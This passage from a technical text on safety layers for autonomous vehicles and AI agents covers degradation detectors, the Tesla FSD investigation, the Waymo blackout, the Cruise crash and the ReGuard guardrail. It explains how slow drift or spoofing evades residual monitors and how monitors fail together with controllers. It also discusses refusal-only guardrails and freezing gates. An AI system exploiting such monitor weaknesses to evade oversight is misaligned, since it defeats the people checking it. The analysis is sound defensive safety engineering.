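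A spike showed an angle of about 50 degrees when the true angle was about 2. The protection responded to a stall that was not happening and pitched the aircraft down, to 8.4 degrees below the horizon the first time. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The safety layer caused the critical failure in this accident, while the primary controller did no harm. The accident also shows the risk of relying on a good record, because the bureau knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Airbus redesigned the check after the accident.

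### Residuals and novelty

A state estimator can serve as a detector because it predicts each measurement before it arrives. The difference between the reading y and the prediction ŷ is the residual, and the usual test raises an alarm when

$$\frac{(y - \hat{y})^2}{\sigma^2} > c,$$

where σ is the normal spread of the difference. With c = 9, about one normal reading in 370 fails. If the estimator expects the wall to be 28 metres away, the radar reads 31 and σ is 0.5 metres, the residual is six standard deviations and the alarm is justified.

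This test misses a slow drift because the estimator moves partway toward each reading and so follows the error. Suppose it corrects its estimate by a fifth of each residual, and the radar's error grows by 10 centimetres per reading. The residual settles at half a metre, which is one standard deviation. After six seconds, at ten readings a second, the radar is wrong by 6 metres and the estimate by more than 5.5. That is nearly all the bias that the braking car in the section on data age left room for, and the residuals have stayed within their normal range. A spoofer who gradually pulls a position away from the true one exploits the same weakness.

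Cameras need something else, since no simple equation predicts an image. A novelty detector is a program, often a neural network, that scores how much the current image differs from those in its training data. Conformal calibration turns the score into an alarm with a known error rate. The designer collects n images from normal driving, scores them, and sets the threshold at the score ranked

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

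from the bottom. A new image from the same conditions then exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most α. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It requires only that the new image is equally likely to rank anywhere among the old ones.

That guarantee allows one false alarm in a hundred images, which is one every ten seconds at ten images a second. To allow only one in ten hours, without requiring a warning to persist across several images, a designer would need at least 359,999 calibration images, and successive frames of one video do not count as independent draws. More seriously, the guarantee does not limit missed detections, so a detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy it.

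A designer can also limit misses by calibrating on degraded images, but the limit then holds only for the mix of degradation in that set. It can hide frequent misses on one kind of degradation, just as the overall target for hazards hid a weak spot in Mootz and colleagues' maze.

Novelty is also an imperfect proxy for danger. A novelty detector may flag an unusual advertisement on a van, which is harmless. It may also rate glare from a low sun as normal because its training images included glare, even when the glare hides a pedestrian. Designers who want to prevent collisions would do better to train the detector on the perception system's errors, if they have enough labelled examples.

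### When the detector and the controller fail together

Suppose the primary controller misses an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and the detector misses one case of degraded sensing in 100. If these errors were independent, they would coincide once in 100,000 encounters. But if half of the controller's failures come from conditions that also make the detector fail, they coincide once in 2,000. That is 50 times the rate calculated from separate tests by assuming independence, and improving the detector on the other half of the cases hardly lowers it.

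A detector fed by the controller's camera is exposed to this because it has to infer from an image that something is missing from it. It may detect heavy fog, which lowers contrast everywhere. But a patch of dust or glare in front of one car, on an otherwise clear road, may leave an image that resembles an empty road. If the detector also shares the controller's neural network, it loses whatever that network discards, as happened to one of the filters in the maze. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several components, as a risk of systems whose acting and evaluating parts share data and representations. It adds that evidence from an evaluating model is worth more the more independent that model is of the system it evaluates.

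A system that checks its own cameras can miss even a simple lens blockage. Electrek reports that an investigation of a Tesla feature that moves the car without anyone at the wheel includes a case in which the system failed to detect a blocked camera and the car hit parked vehicles. Tesla issued software updates in January 2025 to reduce missed blockages from snow and condensation.

The obvious remedy is to add a different kind of sensor. Radar works in fog and dust that block a camera's view, though it gives a coarser picture. Lidar helps less in fog. Rushby suggests "synthetic sensors", which calculate a quantity from unrelated information, such as the distance travelled from engine performance and time. A car with a map could similarly estimate visibility from how close it gets to a known road sign before its camera detects the sign.

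An independent second system helps only if it is allowed to act. The Volvo that Uber used in Tempe had its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was simulating its own product, but even much worse results would have been a large improvement on the actual crash.

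### The investigation of Tesla's detector

The largest public case about a degradation detector involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. Tesla's driver assistance used cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began switching to cameras alone and added a system to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes.

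By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. These are missed and late detections in the sense used here. The agency also found crashes in Tesla's responses in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In those cases the controller and the degradation detector failed in the same conditions, as one would expect when both depend on the same cameras.

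Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars at the time. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA raised the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage of a defect investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. That figure counts cars with the software, whether or not they have been in danger. The agency has not found that a defect exists. It says the data "raise concerns" about the original and the updated detector, and it calls the failure to detect and warn an "alleged defect".

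Nine crashes are also too few, and the count too uncertain, to give a failure rate. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Nobody outside the company can say how many miles FSD has driven in fog, dust or glare, or how often the detector worked in those conditions. The evidence for a problem is how the crashes happened and Tesla's own estimate that its update was relevant to only a third of them.

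The agency's next questions follow the time budget closely. In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked Tesla to state, for each visibility condition and level of severity in which the system hands control to the driver:

- the time from when the obscured area comes into view to when the system recognises it
- the time from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
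- the time from first detection to any alert
- the time from the alert to disengagement, and what the car does with its brakes and steering meanwhile.

It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how far away the cameras can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. With those figures, an engineer could work out whether an alert leaves a driver 2.5 seconds at each speed.

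NHTSA also asks for the detector's cut-off values and its counts of correct and false detections. It asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public, but a designer might make such a change because drivers were tired of false alarms. Drivers take longer to respond to a quieter alert, even if the detector is as fast as before.

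Tesla did have some kind of false alarm problem. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a separate investigation covering 695,000 Teslas, counted about 25,900 incidents of unexpected braking and no crashes. The agency closed it at the end of June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That investigation was not limited to poor visibility, so the two totals don't measure the same detector. Still, they suggest that if Tesla accepted more missed detections to get fewer false alarms, it gave up protection against the more dangerous error.

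Most of Tesla's side of the argument is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's first reply secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own cars. A later reply is confidential in full, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla has said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind that statement, and for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

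Tesla's answers on detection and alert times were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records an extension to 23 September for eight other requests, including those on false braking and the design of the alerts. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still in progress and listed no recall resulting from it. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November, claiming a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions and better speed control in bad weather. Slowing down sooner in fog would lengthen the time budget whatever the detector does, but the claim includes no figures for how soon the car slows or how early it warns the driver.

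## When freezing or stopping is unsafe

When a detector reports degraded sensing, most safety layers respond by stopping the machine. A stop is safe on two conditions: the machine can reach the stopped state with the sensors that still work, and that state stays safe for as long as the machine is in it. Let X be the uncertainty set when the stop begins and c the safety margin, which is negative in a failure. If the machine takes a time t_s to stop and then stays there for a time T, the conditions together are

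$$c(x(t)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x(0) \in X \text{ and all } 0 \le t \le t_s + T.$$

The braking examples so far ended at t_s, when the car stopped. T is harder to bound because it often depends on when help arrives.

### Four machines

| Machine | Sensing it needs in order to stop | What can make the stopped state unsafe | How long the stop can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | None | A person trapped by the arm | Usually indefinitely |
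| Car in a live lane | Almost none to brake, a clear view to the side to pull over | Traffic from behind | Seconds in fog, longer in a quiet street |
| Hovering drone | Position or movement over the ground | Drift, an empty battery | Minutes |
| Aeroplane | It cannot stop in flight | – | – |

A factory arm can usually stop safely because springs close its brakes when the power fails. But if it has pinned a worker against a wall, staying in place does more harm than moving away.

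A car can brake in its lane with almost no sensor data, so it easily meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the traffic. In the fog example from the previous section, a driver who needed 2.5 seconds to react hit the stationary lorry at full speed. A car that stops in that lane creates the same hazard for the next driver.

A drone has to keep measuring its position to hover. If it loses satellite navigation and its cameras, it can only estimate its position by adding up measured accelerations. An error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts that estimate off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Landing at once may be safer than hovering, if nobody is underneath. An aeroplane has to keep flying until it can land, so Auto GCAS ends its recovery in flight.

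### Fail-safe, fail-operational and minimal risk condition

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by going to a state where it does no harm, usually a stop. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls this a safe state and requires only that the remaining risk be reasonable. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, perhaps less well. A factory arm can be fail-safe, but an aeroplane's flight controls have to be fail-operational. A driverless car is in between, since it has to keep steering and sensing its surroundings until it reaches a good place to stop.

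That last stop is called a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the definition is weaker than the name implies. J3016 requires a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest level available. A car stopped in a foggy motorway lane could meet that definition.

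The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum standard to it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also argues that the quality of the stop affects a car's level of automation. A level 4 system reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 system may rely on a person. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this person as someone in the driver's seat who is ready to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right classification for a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, but a driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

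### Graded responses and resuming

A safety layer can do several things before it stops the machine. If a car takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the safety layer can calculate a safe speed from how far the camera can see, then choose its response based on that speed.

| Camera's view | Highest speed at which the car can stop | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
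| 100 m | 31.8 m/s | Drive normally |
| 60 m | 24.0 m/s | Slow down and leave larger gaps |
| 30 m | 16.2 m/s | Slow further and leave the road at the next exit |
| 15 m | 10.7 m/s | Pull over now |
| Nothing | – | Brake in the lane with hazard lights on |

The milder responses need more sensing than the last one. To pull over, the car has to detect that there is a hard shoulder and that it is empty, which it can't do once the camera view is lost. The safety layer should therefore start pulling the car over while the view is still usable, even though this will cause some unnecessary stops.

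The layer also needs a rule for resuming. Suppose it pulls the vehicle over when the estimated view falls below 30 metres and resumes driving when the estimate rises above 30. If the true view is 30 metres and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 metres, half will fall on each side of the threshold. With one independent estimate a second, the layer would switch between stopping and resuming every two seconds on average. If it resumes only above 40 metres, it would wrongly resume about once in 38 minutes, and if it also requires two such estimates in a row, about once in two months. Real estimates are correlated, so the benefit would be smaller, but a gap between the two thresholds removes most of the switching.

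A safety layer can trigger and release repeatedly when its own response improves the sensing. A car that slows in heavy rain may get clearer images because it drives through less spray. The detector then no longer registers a problem, the car speeds up, and the images deteriorate again. To break this cycle, the layer has to assess whether sensing would be good enough at the speed the car will resume, rather than at its current speed.

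The safety layer should check moving off like any other action. In one of the two incidents below, cars waited too long for permission to move, and in the other, a car moved without permission.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the area. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation surged, and the backlog left some cars standing at junctions.

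At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed some figures in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help, but in over 96 per cent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself.

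The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments. Together with Waymo's filing and the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes, it gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
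| 2:18 pm | Firefighters leave for the substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters leave for a building fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of the later units |
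| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the most reports of stopped cars |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven reportedly involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city considers its count far too low because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records.

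SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, and SFCTA's figure is close to the number of stops. Not all of these stops were at dark signals. SFCTA also counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes 63 cars stopped in intersections. These are probably the same cars, but Waymo says some of the cars it retrieved had parked out of the way.

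### One queue for the whole fleet

The confirmation check was a gate, and a car froze if its request went unanswered. One car waiting 20 seconds at a junction does little harm, but a car could not control T, the time it would spend stopped, because the wait had no fixed limit and depended on how many other cars were requesting confirmation at the same time.

A simple model shows how suddenly such a queue can fail. Suppose a company has 2,500 cars and 70 remote workers, which are roughly Waymo's figures according to CBS News and Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The other numbers are invented. Each request takes a worker one minute, and a car normally drives for an hour between requests. About 41 workers are then busy at any time, and hardly anyone waits.

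Now a blackout makes 800 of the cars ask after every ten minutes of driving. Answering them all at once would take 101 workers. With 70, a queue builds until the waiting cars, which send no new requests, bring demand down to what the workers can handle. The wait W in minutes settles where

$$\frac{800}{10 + 1 + W} + \frac{1700}{60 + 1 + W} = 70,$$

which gives W ≈ 6.8. About 350 of the 800 cars are then standing still at any moment, and if the workers answer requests in order of arrival, the 1,700 cars in other places wait just as long. If the cars in the blackout asked half as often, 66 workers would be enough and the average wait would fall to seconds.

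A company that sized its staff for independent requests would not notice this problem on an ordinary day. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the same surge also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called that line 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

Suspending the service did not clear the robotaxis from the streets either. Reports peaked after 5:55, probably because cars on their way to a depot or parking place still had to cross dark junctions. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so it may be better to answer the car at the front of a jam first than to answer requests in order of arrival.

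The cause is not entirely settled. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, but Waymo's filing mentions only the volume of requests. More staff would not have helped any cars that lost contact. A time limit would help in both cases. After a minute without an answer, say, the car would carry out a fallback that needs no approval, such as turning off and parking. Better still, the car could send its request before it reaches the junction and wait out of the way.

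It is also unclear how much the gate improved safety. In its answers about the blackout, Waymo doesn't say how often a remote worker told a car not to cross. If workers almost never do this at dark signals, the company could drop most of the checks at little risk.

Waymo now marks regions with a blackout so that cars there send fewer requests to remote workers, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. At a city hearing in March 2026, company representatives apologised and described a new triage system and more training for hotline staff. They would not disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars, how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic, or when the company would add capacity.

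### What regulators did

*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes rules adopted in April that address several of these failures. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and the department can limit a company's fleet size.

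ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor asked in July for statewide standards for major events after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on Independence Day. This suggests that fixing one trigger leaves others. It does not show that the outage fixes failed, because a holiday crowd is a different trigger from a blackout.

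IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a new state law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028. The 40-minute ambulance delay would have exceeded that limit, but 30 minutes is a very long time for a fire engine to wait. According to CalMatters, a mid-2026 version of the bill required enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That maximum is the right quantity to plan for, but each session also needs a person available to answer.

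The California Public Utilities Commission had said it was looking into the blackout, but the blackout is not among the issues in its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September. The public explanation of why the cars stopped therefore still comes mainly from Waymo.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two into one timeline.

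A human driver in the next lane struck the woman and threw her in front of the Cruise car. According to Exponent, the car could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It braked about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, and a front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then set off again 0.05 seconds later to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

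The car pulled over, a graded response, because it had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the car was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Together, these errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her at impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person.

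The car had already stopped, but it then tried to pull over to the kerb, which it could not do safely with the sensing it had. A car parked at the kerb is normally safer than one stopped in a traffic lane. Moving there safely, though, required confirming that nothing was underneath the car, and it had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away.

Remote workers connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving and they did not have time to help. A simpler check ended the manoeuvre when the trapped woman made a wheel spin. The car detected the slip, entered a degraded mode, and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without this check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel sensors could not detect pedestrians, but they did not depend on the tracking software that had failed.

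Exponent found no hardware or software fault and conceded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show the company in the best possible light. The admissions against Cruise's interest are therefore the most credible part of the reports.

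Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxi jams encouraged a design that cleared the lane so quickly, and recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any collision. The blackout shows that such a wait depends on remote assistance being available. Collisions and dark traffic signals call for different defaults. After a collision, a car should stay put until it or a person has established where everyone nearby is, because moving could kill someone. At a dark signal with a clear view, a long wait is more dangerous than moving off carefully, which is an ordinary manoeuvre.

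### The freezing robot

A robot can also freeze when all its sensors work, because its predictions are too uncertain. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A robot moving through a crowd must predict where people will walk. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy, until every path appears to risk a collision and the robot stops.

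Even one person can leave a robot with no path it classes as safe. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide meets a person 0.5 metres wide in the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide. The robot predicts that the person will walk straight on, with an uncertainty of 0.25 metres per second (one standard deviation) in their sideways speed. If the robot avoids every position the person could occupy within two standard deviations, its predictions leave room to pass only for the next 2.3 seconds. Five seconds ahead, those positions fill a band 5.5 metres wide, which is wider than the corridor. Poor sensing shortens the time available. If the person's present position is also uncertain by 0.2 metres and the two uncertainties add, there is room to pass only for the next 1.5 seconds.

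When a single person approaches, the robot freezes only temporarily, because the forecast gets shorter as the person gets closer. In a steady stream of people, someone is always far enough away that the forecast of their movement blocks the path. Forecasting less far ahead would let the robot move, but it might then enter a gap it cannot get out of.

Trautman and Krause argue that better prediction is not enough to keep a robot moving through a dense crowd. If people walk shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap for the robot, even if it predicts each person's path perfectly. Pedestrians get through such crowds because they make room for one another, so the robot's model has to include how people will respond to the robot. Trautman and Krause proposed a model that predicts everyone's paths jointly.

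This remedy would make a safety layer's guarantee depend on other people's behaviour, and someone looking at a phone may not step aside. The Cruise crash shows the risk of acting on confident predictions of this kind. Before the crash, the car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would clear it in time. She did, but the extra speed left the car less room to respond to what followed. A reasonable compromise is to let the primary controller count on cooperation when it plans a route, and have the safety layer check only that the robot can still stop if nobody cooperates. That works for a slow robot, which can usually stand still safely among pedestrians.

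### Recovery actions for AI agents

Software that supervises AI agents can often only refuse actions. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that refusal can itself cause harm. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, blocking its next command does not prevent the crash. They therefore propose a guardrail that works like a safety filter, in which a monitor recognises dangerous actions and a backup policy replaces them.

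Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which reads a text description of the situation. It learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator. For each situation z and action a it estimates a value Q, trained to satisfy

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{ \ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a') \Big\}.$$

Here s′ is the true state after the action, z′ is the agent's new internal summary, and ℓ is the distance to failure, for example to the nearest obstacle. With γ close to 1, Q is approximately the smallest distance to failure the agent will ever have if it takes the action and then does its best to recover. This is the earlier Hamilton–Jacobi calculation, but learned by trial and error and without an opponent. If Q is positive, ReGuard allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes one chosen for its high Q.

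In the main test, each method steered a simulated car past obstacles by choosing left, right or straight on.

| Method | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

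ReGuard came fairly close to matching the filter that had access to the true state. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative, because GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting and much stronger models now exist. The monitor also underestimated the risk, flagging only 56 per cent of the actions from which ReGuard's own recovery then failed.

In a second test, other language models drove and the guardrails intervened. A guardrail that could only stop had the lowest failure rate, but Pandya and colleagues explain that this was an artefact of the simulation, which ended when the guardrail intervened, before the car could crash. It completed no more trips than the unguarded models. Any evaluation that ends the episode at a stop will favour stopping in this way, because it sets T to zero.

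Adding a recovery policy to the stop-only monitor hardly helped, even when that policy drove well by itself. The monitor had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a failure at the next step, and by then recovery was often impossible. The researchers trained ReGuard's monitor and recovery policy together, so the monitor intervenes while the policy can still recover. How early a detector has to react (the time budget from the previous section) therefore depends on what the system will do next.

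The same approach worked for a shopping agent that had to get a basket under $50 before an automatic checkout and could remove at most five items. Refusing to act would have let the purchase go through. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight baskets, as did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five, but eight baskets are too few to rank the methods.

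In a third setting, the guardrail advised a simulated human driver. The share of safe trips rose from 45 to 64 per cent, and from 26 to 42 per cent with a driver who followed only urgent advice. The researchers gave the guardrail the correct manoeuvre in advance, so the test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it could choose the right manoeuvre.

Training ReGuard requires a simulator that reports true outcomes, and its developers trained it for one fixed definition of failure. They did not test it with degraded observations, and their theory assumes for simplicity that the agent's internal summary corresponds to a single true state. The Cruise problem therefore remains open. A recovery action usually needs better information than a stop does, so a guardrail with poor observations may choose, with high confidence, a manoeuvre that makes matters worse. The researchers note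 that a stricter version could require safety in every state consistent with the summary, but they did not test one.

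## Searching for the conditions that cause failure

A safety layer that passes ordinary tests may still fail under a particular combination of noise, delay and timing. Testers can look for such combinations by deliberately degrading the sensors, usually in simulation. There are too many combinations to try them all, and most are harmless, so testers need a good way to choose which ones to try.

### A test campaign

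A campaign has five steps:

1. Name the critical failure and the margin that measures how close a run came to it.
2. Choose which kinds of degradation to vary, and over what ranges.
3. Inject the faults while the whole system is running, so that each action affects what the sensors measure next.
4. Record the outcome, the smallest margin and every intervention by the safety layer.
5. Run more tests near the places where the outcome changes, to locate the failure surface more precisely.

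The second step can matter more than the search method. On Qantas flight 72, the aircraft dived when a false spike arrived just as the computers' 1.2-second hold from an earlier spike ended. Suppose a tester divides a ten-second run into 100 equal slots and places spikes in two of them at random. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 88 are 1.2 seconds apart, so random tests would hit the dangerous timing about once in 56 runs, while a tester who modelled only steady errors would never find it.

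The ranges also have to extend past the failure surface. The car in the braking example crashes when 20t + b exceeds 10, where t is the delay in seconds and b is the range bias in metres. Delays up to 0.2 seconds and biases up to 5 metres together use at most 9 of the 10 metres of margin. A test campaign limited to those ranges would find no crashes and would show only that the failure surface lies outside them.

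Testers can also vary how long a fault lasts. The fault-injection toolkit from Possenti and colleagues schedules each fault as a burst of consecutive frames, with clean frames before and after. It applies at most one fault per frame, so a tester has to change the schedule to combine faults.

Recorded sensor data are not enough for the third step because the car in the recording drives the same way whatever the software under test decides.

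### Checking the injected fault

Where a fault enters the system can decide the result. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, adds noise to the measured position of a robot's arm. The noise did not reduce success when it reached only the policy. When the same noise went into the state estimate of the controller that moves the arm, an error of 2 centimetres halved success. A real sensor fault would affect both, so testing the policy alone would have missed this failure.

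The fault a test delivers may also differ from the one the tester requested. *Alpha* (2026) tested a robot controlled by a language model, requesting sensor delays of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. All three exceeded the simulator's available history, so every run delivered the same position error of 2.5 centimetres. The paper reports this problem. Without that disclosure, a graph of success against requested delay could have suggested that the robot tolerated a delay of 1.5 seconds just as well as one of 0.6.

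*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) injects delay into a driving loop by keeping the old command in force for 50 to 200 milliseconds after the computer has finished a new one. If the computation takes longer than the control period, the actual delay is the computing time, so testers need to measure the delay as well as set it.

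### Four ways to choose the next test

A grid sweep tests every combination of a few chosen values for each condition. It requires no assumptions about the shape of the failure surface, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of conditions. With ten values per condition, two conditions take 100 runs and six take a million. A grid can also miss a failure region that lies between its points.

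Random sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation, draws conditions from the distribution the tester expects in use. It works with any number of conditions, but if one run in a million fails, finding the first failure takes a million runs on average.

Boundary-seeking sampling uses a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to decide where to test next. The model fits the margins measured so far. For any untested point x it then gives a predicted margin μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for that prediction. One common rule is to test the point with the smallest value of

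$$\frac{|\mu(x)|}{\sigma(x)},$$

because that is where the model is least sure whether the system would fail.

| Candidate test | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Ratio | Chance that the predicted outcome is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 m | 2 m | 3 | 0.1% |
| B | 1 m | 0.5 m | 2 | 2% |
| C | 3 m | 4 m | 0.75 | 23% |

The rule picks C, although B has the smaller predicted margin. This approach can save many runs when there are only a few conditions and the margin varies smoothly. It works less well when the margin jumps. It also works poorly when the sensor error can change at every step, because a run of 50 steps then has at least 50 variables.

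Falsification uses optimisation to search for the conditions with the smallest margin. The optimiser can be a general-purpose one that requires no knowledge of how the system works inside, but if it finds no failure, that does not prove there is none. Falsification also ignores how likely the conditions are. In the braking example, it would move towards the longest delay and the largest bias, which the tester could have guessed and which reveal little about where failures begin.

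A tester might combine these methods by starting with a coarse grid, running falsification in the regions that look safe, and using boundary-seeking sampling to refine the boundary between safe and failing regions.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* introduced a search for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. Almost any system fails under extreme enough conditions, so engineers need to know which failures are plausible.

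The method treats a run as a series of steps. At each step t, the simulator is in a state s_t and the search chooses a disturbance δ_t, such as a sensor error or a gust of wind. A model of the environment gives the probability p of each disturbance. If E is the set of critical failures and T the final step, the aim is

$$\max_{\delta_0, \dots, \delta_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(\delta_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

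This is a decision problem in which the search plays against the system under test. It receives a reward R at every step:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(\delta_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

Here R_E is a large bonus and d is the miss distance, or how far the run was from failure. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total.

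Suppose the braking car's range sensor takes a reading every 0.2 seconds, when the car is 43, 39, 35 and 31 metres from the wall. Each reading is exact with a probability of 90 per cent, and it is too long by 3, 6 or 9 metres with probabilities of 6, 3 and 1 per cent. The car brakes at the first reading of 43.3 metres or less and needs 33.3 metres to stop. Braking at 31 metres is too late, so a crash takes three bad readings in a row. With a bonus of 100, some of the possible runs score as follows:

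| Errors in successive readings | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
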